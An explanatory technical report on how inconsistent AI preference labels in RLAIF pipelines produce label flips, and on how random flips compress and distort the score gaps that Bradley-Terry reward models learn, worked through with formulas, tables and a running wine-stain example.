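# How inconsistent AI preference labels affect reward models and the policies trained on them

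## How AI verdicts become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences supplied by another language model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT, in which people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model's scores. RLAIF follows the same steps but replaces the people with an AI labeler, a language model that reads a written principle and two responses and picks the better one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. However, an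 AI labeler does not always give the same verdict on the same pair, which is the weakness this report examines.

### From a principle to a stored label

Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper. The model being trained, called the policy, has produced two responses. Response A gives the right method in three sentences. Response B gives the same method, adds advice for a stain that has already dried, and is a page long. The principle is to choose the response that is more helpful to the user.

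Lee and colleagues, who worked with Google's PaLM 2 models, built the labeler's prompt from a preamble with instructions, a few optional worked examples, the pair of responses, and a closing line that asks for "1" or "2". They took the probabilities the labeler assigned to those two answers and scaled them to sum to one. For the wine stain, that might give 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Because labelers tend to favour a position, they ran every pair again in the reverse order and averaged the results. If the second run gave A only 0.5, the pair would enter the dataset with a soft label of 0.6 for A. A simpler pipeline stores only the labeler's choice, "A preferred, B rejected", so the dataset doesn't record how close the labeler was to choosing B.

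Labels of this kind were good enough to train on even then. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's summaries 73% of the time. The starting model had been fine-tuned on example summaries but not yet on preferences.

### The reward model

The reward model is a network that assigns a single number, $r(x,y)$, to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To learn numbers from comparisons it needs an assumption that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

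$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. With a gap of 0, each response has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3.

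Training adjusts the network so that the stored labels become probable. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network already scores A two points above B and the label says A, the loss is 0.13. If the label says B, the loss is 2.13, and training reduces the gap even if that label is a mistake. If a soft label gives A a probability $p$, the loss is $p$ times the loss for "A preferred" plus $1-p$ times the loss for "B preferred". Lee and colleagues trained their reward models this way.

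### The policy

The reward model has learned a proxy reward, a stand-in for quality that a computer can calculate millions of times. To test it, experimenters need a second score that represents true quality, called the gold reward, which often comes from a larger reward model. If the proxy reward ranks the page-long answer about the jumper above the short one and the gold reward ranks them the other way round, a policy trained to increase the proxy reward will write longer and worse answers.

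The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N at 100, the user gets the response with the highest proxy reward out of 100, which may be one of the best responses or one of those the reward model overrates most.

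Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. In its usual form it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy it started from. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are identical; a policy that began by giving A and B equally often and now gives A nine times in ten has moved 0.37 nats, the natural-logarithm unit. Best-of-N moves the distribution of outputs by at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, about 1.8 nats at N = 16, so both methods fit on one scale.

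The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. If A and B were the only possible responses, equally likely at the start, and A's reward were two points higher, the trained policy would choose A 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy follow the reward model more closely, including its errors. Lambert argues that the penalty is needed because the reward is at best a proxy.

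Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the stored labels without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of each score.

### Where the verdicts come apart

Inconsistency enters at the first step, and it has at least four sources.

A language model chooses its words by sampling from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The study is small and the models are now old.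 Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so the numbers reflect both sampling and the effect of order.

Some inconsistency remains at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times over the same comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. Pairs of runs disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts. The suspected causes are in the servers, such as rounding that varies with how the provider batches requests, but Ayyagari did not test them. The rate also varies widely between labelers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. These percentages are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's, which measure how often a labeler goes against its own majority verdict. If it does so with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 10% on Yagubyan's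 measure is equivalent to 18% on Ayyagari's.

The order in which the responses are shown is a larger problem. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and showed every pair to the labeler in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the labeler preferred a different answer after the swap, or if its verdict changed to or from a tie. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. When one model had written all six answers, the rates were 25.0% and 43.6%. (The paper's abstract gives "nearly a quarter" for both models, which fits only Gemini.) The same-model rates are the better guide to RLAIF, where the two responses usually come from the same policy.

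Newer labelers still change some verdicts when the order of the responses changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested models released up to early 2026 at temperature 0. Among the 16 labelers given the order test, the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Labelers tended to be less consistent on the harder JudgeBench material, but two of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent there than on MT-Bench.

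The wording of the labeler's prompt also affects its verdicts. Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten of the pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This sample is too small to estimate a rate reliably, but each majority was taken over 20 trials, so the changes are hard to attribute to chance.

An ambiguous principle can also make labels inconsistent. "More helpful to the user" can mean quick to act on, which favours the short answer about the jumper, or complete, which favours the long one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had several models compare pairs of responses using one short written principle at a time. Where a principle applied, the same model voted the same way across repeated runs 80.5% of the time, and two different models agreed about 72%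 of the time. Their principles came from an automatic procedure that often yields vague ones, so carefully written principles might do better. Results from Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, suggest that more detail can help a lot. When they replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with detailed rulings on edge cases, over 300 lines of them in one case, disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. But their models were classifying single conversations, where explicit exclusions settle many cases. It is less clear that any list of rulings could settle which of two decent answers is more helpful.

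### Kinds of flip

A reversal between two runs shows instability, but we need a reference label to tell which verdict is wrong. A flip is a recorded label that is the opposite of the reference label, and the flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the share of labels that are flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2 and notes that no method can learn from labels at 0.5 because they are pure noise.

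The flip rate $\varepsilon$ depends on the choice of reference. Yagubyan uses the labeler's own majority verdict, while other studies use human judgments or a dataset's original labels before the experimenters tampered with them. Order-swap tests have no reference, but one can still calculate how much reversals add to the flip rate. If the two orders give opposite verdicts, exactly one is a flip, whatever the reference is. A pipeline that asks once, in a random order, will therefore record a flip on half of those pairs on average. Leaving ties aside, a 17% reversal rate adds 8.5 percentage points to $\varepsilon$, on top of the verdicts that are wrong in both orders.

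A random flip is equally likely on every pair, whatever the pair contains. Purely random flips are artificial, as in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a randomly drawn 0% to 50% of a public set of preference pairs. The probability of a content-dependent flip varies with the pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both random flips and length-dependent flips that biased the corrupted labels towards shorter responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) made flips more likely when the two sides were close, although its labels were unusual in that they recorded which of two preferences was stronger.

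Inconsistency in AI labels mostly depends on the content being compared, even when its immediate cause is chance. In Yagubyan's data, 14 of the 29 pairs had an average minority share of 2.9% and the other 15 had an average of 23.6%, so the overall average of 13.6% is a poor description of a typical pair. Ayyagari found the same concentration at temperature 0. The verdict changed between runs on only about one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

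Pipelines also differ in how long a verdict lasts. Suppose the labeler favours the short answer about the jumper in 80% of draws. A pipeline with binary labels queries the labeler once, so one time in five it stores the long answer as the winner, and every pass through the data repeats that label. Lee and colleagues also tried direct-RLAIF, which has no reward model. Instead, the labeler scores each new response from 1 to 10 while reinforcement learning runs, so an unlucky judgment affects one update and the next update uses a new query. But new queries don't correct an error that recurs. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated itself almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1), while its choices between first and second position were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Asking it again with the answers in the same order would mostly return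 the same mistake.

### Converting published noise rates

Experiments that add noise on purpose do it in two ways, and the percentages look alike. Some swap labels, as *Aligning to Illusions* does, and then the stated rate is the flip rate. Others replace labels with random ones. A coin toss that replaces a correct binary label still lands on the correct side half the time, so replacing a share $q$ of the labels gives

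$$\varepsilon = \frac{q}{2}$$

Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones flips 12.5% of all labels, and replacing all of them flips 50%. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the labels were already flipped, replacing a fraction $q$ at random brings the total to $(1-q)\,\varepsilon_0 + q/2$. For example, if 10% were already flipped and half the labels are replaced, the total is 30%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the replacement convention, so its "50% corruption" means that half the training labels were replaced at random. At that level, its reward model still correctly ranked 75.7% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set. Accuracy dropped to 53.2%, close to guessing, only at 100% corruption. The 50% level is equivalent to a swap rate of about 25%, whereas labels swapped at a 50% rate would carry no information. The equivalence is approximate because the study's labels were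 graded by strength of preference, so a random replacement could change the strength without changing the direction.

Inconsistent verdicts may cancel out in training. A reward model sees thousands of pairs, so if the wrong verdicts don't push its scores in a consistent direction, the correct ones could still determine the ranking. Something similar happens on leaderboards, where Ayyagari's individual verdicts varied but the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. However, a leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts on each model, whereas a reward model has to score single responses, most of them unlike any it saw in training. The wrong verdicts may instead cause scoring errors on particular kinds of responses, which a policy then learns to produce because it is trained to maximize the proxy reward. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues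 that reward models memorize wrong labels and that policies exploit the resulting blind spots.

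## What a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from random flips

Random flips are the easiest label errors to analyse because every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. Assuming an unlimited supply of labels simplifies the analysis further by removing sampling error, so only the effect of the flips is left. A few lines of algebra give that effect for a single pair, but it is harder to work out when one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once.

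### The flip formula

Suppose the labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a fault in the pipeline then reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the stored labels at random. The reference label here is the one the pipeline would have stored without the fault. A stored label favours A if the labeler chose A and no reversal followed, or if the labeler chose B and a reversal did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

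$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

For a reward gap $d$, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is $-\tilde p \log \sigma(d) - (1-\tilde p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - \tilde p$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = \tilde p$, which means

$$d = \ln\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of $\tilde p$. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states as a standard result that minimizing the loss gives the log-odds, and adds that the log-odds equal the true reward gap if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same altered probability for DPO, so the formula applies there too.

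| True preference $p$ | Gap at ε = 0 | Gap at ε = 0.1 | Gap at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.07 |
| Ceiling | none | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Every gap in the table keeps its sign, because $\tilde p$ is above one half whenever $p$ is, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all the gaps are zero, and above it the model learns the reverse of every preference. A reward model trained on labels of which 40% were reversed at random therefore still ranks each pair in the right order, given enough labels.

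The gaps shrink, and they shrink unevenly. A pair close to even keeps about $1-2\varepsilon$ of its gap, which is 80% at a flip rate of 0.1. The pair with a 99% preference keeps only 46%. The reason is that no value of $p$ can raise $\tilde p$ above $1-\varepsilon$, so no gap can exceed

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% flips, this ceiling is 2.20. Flips compress the top of the scale most. Without them, the gap for the 99% pair is 2.4 larger than the gap for the 90% pair. With 10% flips the difference is 0.6, and with 25% it is 0.22. A reward model trained on such labels still separates good answers from bad ones, but it gives similar gaps to a clear improvement and an overwhelming one.

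A modified loss can undo the shrinkage if the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, but *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds that flips still multiply the estimation error by a factor of order $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

### Why the shrunken gaps do not add up

In a Bradley-Terry model, differences between scores have to add up, so if A scores two points above B and B scores two points above C, A scores four points above C. Random flips produce labels that don't fit this rule.

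Suppose we add a third answer, C, to the short and long answers about the wine stain, A and B. C recommends a hot wash, which would ruin the jumper. The true gaps are 2 between A and B and 2 between B and C, so the gap between A and C is 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the flip formula turns each gap of 2 into a target of 1.42 and the gap of 4 into a target of 2.05. But scores that match the two smaller targets put A 2.83 above C, so no single set of scores can match all three.

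Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 1.42 + 1.42 − 2.05, or nearly 0.8. Xing models the limited attention of human evaluators as a multiplier on each true gap. Equal multipliers on all pairs are harmless because they only rescale the scores, but unequal ones generally make the sum non-zero. Random flips of 10% of labels act as unequal multipliers, since they multiply a gap of 2 by 0.71 and a gap of 4 by 0.51.

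Since an exact match is impossible, training settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs the labeler sees most often. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, when one policy writes both responses in each pair and data is unlimited, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy's output. It follows (their Theorem 2) that if no Bradley-Terry model matches the preferences exactly, some other policy that writes the same responses in different proportions would yield different reward gaps.

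The table below uses the jumper answers to show how large the effect can be. It gives the best fit at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for three policies that write A, B and C in different proportions.

| Share of A, B and C in the policy's output | A − B | B − C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.75 |
| One third each | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.33 | 0.85 | 2.18 |
| Target from the flip formula | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.05 |

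The policy that mostly writes A produces the most misleading scores. The true gaps are equal, but the fitted gap between B and C is only about two thirds of the gap between A and B. This policy rarely produces B and C together, so their fitted gap depends mainly on their separate comparisons with A, where the ceiling has compressed C's disadvantage. Without flips, all three policies would produce the same scores, with gaps of 2, 2 and 4.

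The order of the answers is still correct in every row, and the result of Munos and colleagues explains why. Random flips change a response's average win rate from $w$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)w + \varepsilon$, which doesn't change which of two responses has the higher win rate. In a Bradley-Terry model, a higher average win rate against the same opponents means a higher score. So if one policy writes both responses, and the reward model can give every response its own score, random flips distort the gaps between scores but preserve the ranking.

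That protection disappears when the pipeline pairs responses differently. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is one point better than A, but the labeler compares it only with the hot-wash answer, C. The other comparisons are A against B and B against C. The true gap between D and C is 5, which the flips reduce to 2.14. The fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 2.83, so the fit ranks A above D by about 0.7 points, although D is better. Even a much better D would rank below A, because its fitted gap over C cannot exceed 2.20.

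In this example, labels are unlimited and most labels on every compared pair favour the better answer. The error comes entirely from adding up gaps that the flips have shrunk by different amounts. It affects A and D, a pair the labeler never saw, and the purpose of a reward model is to score unseen pairs. Xing gives a related example with three items in which all three pairs are compared. The majority label is correct for every pair, yet the fit ranks B above A because the true difference shows up ten times more strongly in the labels for B and C than in those for A and C.

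Elo chess ratings use the same formula and have the same problem. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes games in which the players have a clear order of strength but no set of ratings fits all their win probabilities, and shows that Elo can misrank them. In one example, the second player loses narrowly to the first and beats the third heavily. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that ratings depend on who plays whom when the players have no consistent order of strength. Random flips make the scores depend on the pairings even though they leave a clear order in the labels.

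Preference datasets often contain just two responses for each prompt, so they may have no triangle like A, B and C. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that $N$ responses then supply only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate each score separately. The reward model can still estimate scores by learning from features that responses to different prompts share, but these shared features also bring back the conflict. Suppose each factual error lowers a response's true score by two points. Pairs that differ by one error have a target of 1.42 and pairs that differ by two have a target of 2.05, whichever prompts they come from. No set of scores for zero, one and two errors can meet all of those targets.

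### The randomness that Bradley-Terry expects

A label that favours the lower-scoring response isn't necessarily a flip. When two responses' scores differ by 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 12% of labels will favour the lower-scoring one, so a dataset that fits the model perfectly will contain such labels.

In Sun and colleagues' account of where this randomness could come from, each response has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model instead. They add that randomness within each judgment can produce the same Bradley-Terry formula, which is the more natural explanation when a single AI labeler samples its verdicts.

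Such randomness can affect a large share of the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model and kept them fixed throughout training. Even with no added corruption, 33.6% of the labels favored the response with the lower true score. The scaling trend seen with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Sun and colleagues calculated a similar figure for pairs of responses from one language model. If the responses' true scores are normally distributed, labelers who follow Bradley-Terry pick the better response only 67.5% of the time when the standard deviation is 1, and 84.3% of the time when it is about 3.2.

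The frozen labels have a flip rate of 0.336 relative to the noiseless verdict, but they have no flips beyond the randomness that Bradley-Terry already predicts. A reward model trained on enough of them would therefore learn the correct gaps. Putting 0.336 into the flip formula would wrongly predict a ceiling of 0.68 on every gap, when there is no ceiling.

Random flips are hard to detect from the overall rate. If the experimenters had also reversed 10% of those labels at random, the share that differed from the noiseless verdict would have risen only from 33.6% to 36.9%. The effect is much larger on pairs with a wide reward gap. With a gap of 0.5, Bradley-Terry predicts that 38% of labels favour the worse response, and 10% random flips raise that to 40%. With a gap of 6, the share rises from 0.25% to 10.2%. An engineer can therefore best detect random flips by relabelling pairs in which one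 response is obviously better, because Bradley-Terry randomness alone would almost never favour the worse response there.

The expected randomness also helps the model infer the size of a gap. If A beats B in 62% of labels and C in 98%, the model can infer gaps of about 0.5 and 4. If A won every comparison with both, the model could learn that A is best but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons with Boltzmann noise, the kind that Bradley-Terry assumes, reveal the relative sizes of rewards, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only their order. It adds that many other kinds of noise don't have this property.

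Best-of-N needs only the order of the rewards, because it picks the top response whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that can take a gamble, winning a prize half the time and losing 10 points otherwise. Knowing that the agent prefers winning to losing isn't enough to decide whether it should gamble. Size also matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward gap determines how far the policy moves towards the better response.

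Perfectly consistent labels also cause a problem, because no finite reward gap minimizes the loss. If A wins every comparison with B, the loss is 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice the gap stops growing when training ends or when other pairs that share the same features limit it, and its final size is a poor measure of how much better A is. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality, partly because log-odds diverge as a preference approaches certainty.

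When an AI labeler's verdicts hardly vary, as with the Qwen model that Norman and colleagues tested, repeating them gives almost no information about the size of the gap between two responses. Random flips would stop the fitted gaps from growing without limit, but they would not add that information. At a flip rate of 0.1, every pair on which such a labeler always agrees with itself has the same target gap of 2.20, however close the two responses are.

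Some noise shrinks all score gaps by the same factor. If a labeler follows Bradley-Terry, doubling its temperature halves every gap, so a 90% preference becomes 75%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used noise of this kind to test its method on less reliable preferences. Random flips at a rate of 0.1875 would also turn 90% into 75%, but they would reduce a 99% preference to 81%, while doubling the temperature reduces it to 91%. Temperature noise leaves the scores correct apart from their scale, because the halved gap between A and C still equals the halved gap between A and B plus the halved gap between B and C.

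Binary labels are not enough to recover the scale of the rewards. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise level and shows that the labels determine only the reward gap divided by that level. A large quality difference judged with a lot of noise can therefore produce the same labels as a small one judged with little noise. This doesn't affect the order of responses to a single prompt, but a reward gap of 1 may represent different amounts of quality on different prompts.

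### When the order fails

Under the flip formula, the best gap for each pair keeps its sign. But a reward model can learn those signs only if it can represent suitable gaps for all the pairs together, and the fourth jumper answer was one example where it can't. Simple reward models can also fail to learn the signs even when some setting of their weights would order every pair correctly.

Random flips cause trouble because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes a disagreement with a label more when the model's reward gap is larger, so one confident mistake can add more loss than several hesitant ones. If training instead counted the labels a reward model agreed with, random flips would shrink the better model's lead but not reverse it. A model that agrees with a share $a$ of the labels before flipping agrees with $(1-2\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon$ of them afterward. With 10% flips, a model at 80%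 drops to 74% and a model at 70% drops to 66%. But the count is impractical to optimize, because small changes to the weights usually leave it unchanged, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is smooth.

Long and Servedio (2009) proved this weakness formally in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. They studied boosting, which builds a classifier from a weighted vote of simple rules, with a broad class of convex losses that includes Bradley-Terry's logistic loss. For any such loss and any random flip rate between 0 and 0.5, they constructed a dataset of four examples that a weighted vote can classify perfectly. After the flips, the weights that minimize the loss misclassify two of the four. Stopping training early does not prevent the failure. Neither does limiting the total size of the weights, although that case requires a different dataset and the error rate comes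 arbitrarily close to one half.

The theorem also applies to reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of features because, as Sun and colleagues note, fitting such a model is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. Suppose the features are points for accuracy and points for detail, and the true preference is always for the more accurate response. The table applies Long and Servedio's construction to the Bradley-Terry loss with 10% flips. Each difference is the better response's points minus the worse response's.

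| Number of pairs | Accuracy difference | Detail difference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |

A model that scored only accuracy would order all four pairs correctly. The fitted model gives a reward of 0.05 per point of accuracy and 0.19 per point of detail, and it reverses the two pairs in the middle row.

The flips cause this by putting a ceiling on the ideal gap. Because the unflipped labels are perfectly consistent, the ideal gap is 2.20 for every pair. The pair that differs by 50 points reaches it with a weight of only 0.044 per point of accuracy, and a much larger weight would greatly increase the loss on that pair's flipped labels. But a weight of 0.044 gives the other three pairs gaps of only 0.044. The model can reduce its loss by rewarding detail, which raises the last pair's gap by five times the detail weight and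 lowers each of the two middle gaps by the detail weight. Without flips, a larger accuracy weight would lower the loss on all four pairs, so the model would have no reason to shrink the gap on any of them.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model causes the failure in Long and Servedio's paper, which became known for the claim that convex losses fail under label noise. They showed that a wider family of losses fails in the same way, then trained other kinds of model on the same data. Their boosting algorithm learned the best possible predictor at any flip rate below 0.5 when it built decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, and it failed only when it built a linear model. Consistent with this, Long and Servedio had noted that a model free to choose any output could give every example the same low confidence, so that every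 flipped label would add the same loss.

The argument by Mansour and colleagues is persuasive for classifiers, and it suggests that random flips do less harm to a large network trained end to end than to a weighted sum of fixed features. But it assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it doesn't show that a flexible reward model will score new responses correctly. A Bradley-Terry reward model also can't set every gap independently, however large the network, because each gap must be a difference between two scores. That constraint put A above D in the jumper example.

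A weighted sum can still learn the right order from randomly flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers features that follow a normal distribution and flips that are independent of the features. In that case, older statistical results guarantee that the flips leave the relative weights unbiased and distort only their overall scale, so the order stays correct with enough data. In Long and Servedio's very different dataset, one pair is 50 times further apart in accuracy than the others. The features of real responses may not resemble either case, so we cannot tell from either result how flips will affect a particular reward model.

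Sun and colleagues offer a more general guarantee. They argue that a reward model used to select among responses needs only to rank every pair as the true reward does (order consistency), not to predict preference probabilities accurately. They assume that labelers are right at least half the time, and more often when the true rewards differ more. Labels with random flips satisfy this assumption. Under it, by their Proposition 9, a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy labels will also agree with the true order.

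The required agreement is very high. Writing $t$ for the paper's tolerance, which must be below 0.15, and $\delta$ for a second constant between 0 and 1, the model has to match at least $1 - \delta t$ of the noisy labels. The guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs is then

$$1 - 4t - \delta - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which the labels are not reliable enough. Whatever the choice of $t$ and $\delta$, this is above zero only if the model contradicts fewer than one label in 16. A guarantee of 80% requires it to contradict no more than one in 400. With a random flip rate of 0.1, even a model with a perfect ranking contradicts at least one label in ten. The reliability condition is out of reach too, since it demands labels that are right more than 90.6% of the time, and 10% flips hold every pair to 90% or less.

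The proposition gives a sufficient condition, so the order may still be correct when that condition isn't met. At a flip rate of 0.1, the argument for a correct order has to rely on the flip formula itself, a reward model flexible enough to fit the altered preferences, and a sampling scheme that doesn't compare good responses only with weak ones.

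## When random flips average out and when they do not

The flip formula assumes unlimited labels, but real datasets are finite. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that each pair in open preference datasets usually appears only once, with a single binary label. Any averaging must therefore happen across different pairs.

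The case for expecting it runs roughly as follows. If a reward model trains on many pairs in which one response is more accurate than the other, most labels favour accuracy. The flips push the other way, but there are fewer of them, so the total push still favours accuracy. This argument needs five premises:

1. The flips are independent of one another.
2. The flip rate is below one half.
3. Similar pairs share what the model learns, so correct labels on some pairs can outweigh flips on others.
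4. The dataset contains enough such pairs.
5. The model does not memorize individual labels.

### One verdict in place of a soft label

The label $y$ is 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. At any reward gap $d$, the Bradley-Terry loss is linear in $y$. If the labeler favours A with probability $p$, the average loss over its verdicts therefore equals the loss for a soft label of $p$. The average slope, which determines how training changes the gap, also equals the soft label's slope, because the slope $\sigma(d) - y$ is linear in $y$ too.

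Suppose the labeler favours the short answer about the jumper 70% of the time and the current gap is zero. A soft label of 0.7 gives a slope of −0.2, which widens the gap in favour of the short answer. A single sampled verdict gives −0.5 seven times in ten and +0.5 three times in ten, so the average is still −0.2 and sampling adds only variance. The slope from a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than twice the size of the average slope, but averaging over 100 similar pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.046.

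Lin and colleagues treat the difference between the two losses as a bias, but in their formula the recorded winner is always the response the labeler is more likely to choose. This fits a pipeline that stores the labeler's most probable answer, where a 70% preference always becomes a label of 1. If the pipeline instead samples one verdict, the errors have a mean of zero and the formula doesn't fit.

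They also calculate that estimating $p$ for one pair to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on $p$ and on the confidence required. They conclude that labeling every pair this thoroughly would cost too much. If the averaging argument holds, it is also unnecessary, because a reward model can learn about as much from 97 similar pairs labeled once each as from one pair labeled 97 times.

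### The cost in labels

Suppose the labeler favours A over B 55% of the time. Random flips at a rate of 0.1 reduce this to 54%, so the lean away from an even split shrinks from 5 points to 4. The randomness of each label hardly changes, because a label on a near-tied pair is close to a coin toss with or without flips. The error in an average of $n$ labels falls with $\sqrt n$. Making up for a lean that has shrunk by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ therefore takes

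$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 4 times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4. To be 95% sure that most labels favour A in this example, an engineer would need about 270 labels without flips and about 420 with them.

The cost is higher for clear-cut pairs. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely a label determines a quantity, gives the general formula. With $\tilde p$ again the probability of a label for A after flips, the number of labels needed to estimate the reward gap rises by a factor of

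$$\frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

| True preference $p$ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 77 | 607 |

When the better response is preferred 99% of the time, the evidence about the size of the gap between the two responses comes from the rare labels that favour the worse one. Without flips, one label in 100 favours the worse response. If 10% of labels are flipped, about eleven flipped labels favour it for every genuine one, and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

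These factors apply to estimating the size of the gap and assume that the engineer knows $\varepsilon$ and corrects for it. The direction of a clear preference still takes few labels to learn. With three labels on the 99% pair and 10% flips, the majority is right 97% of the time.

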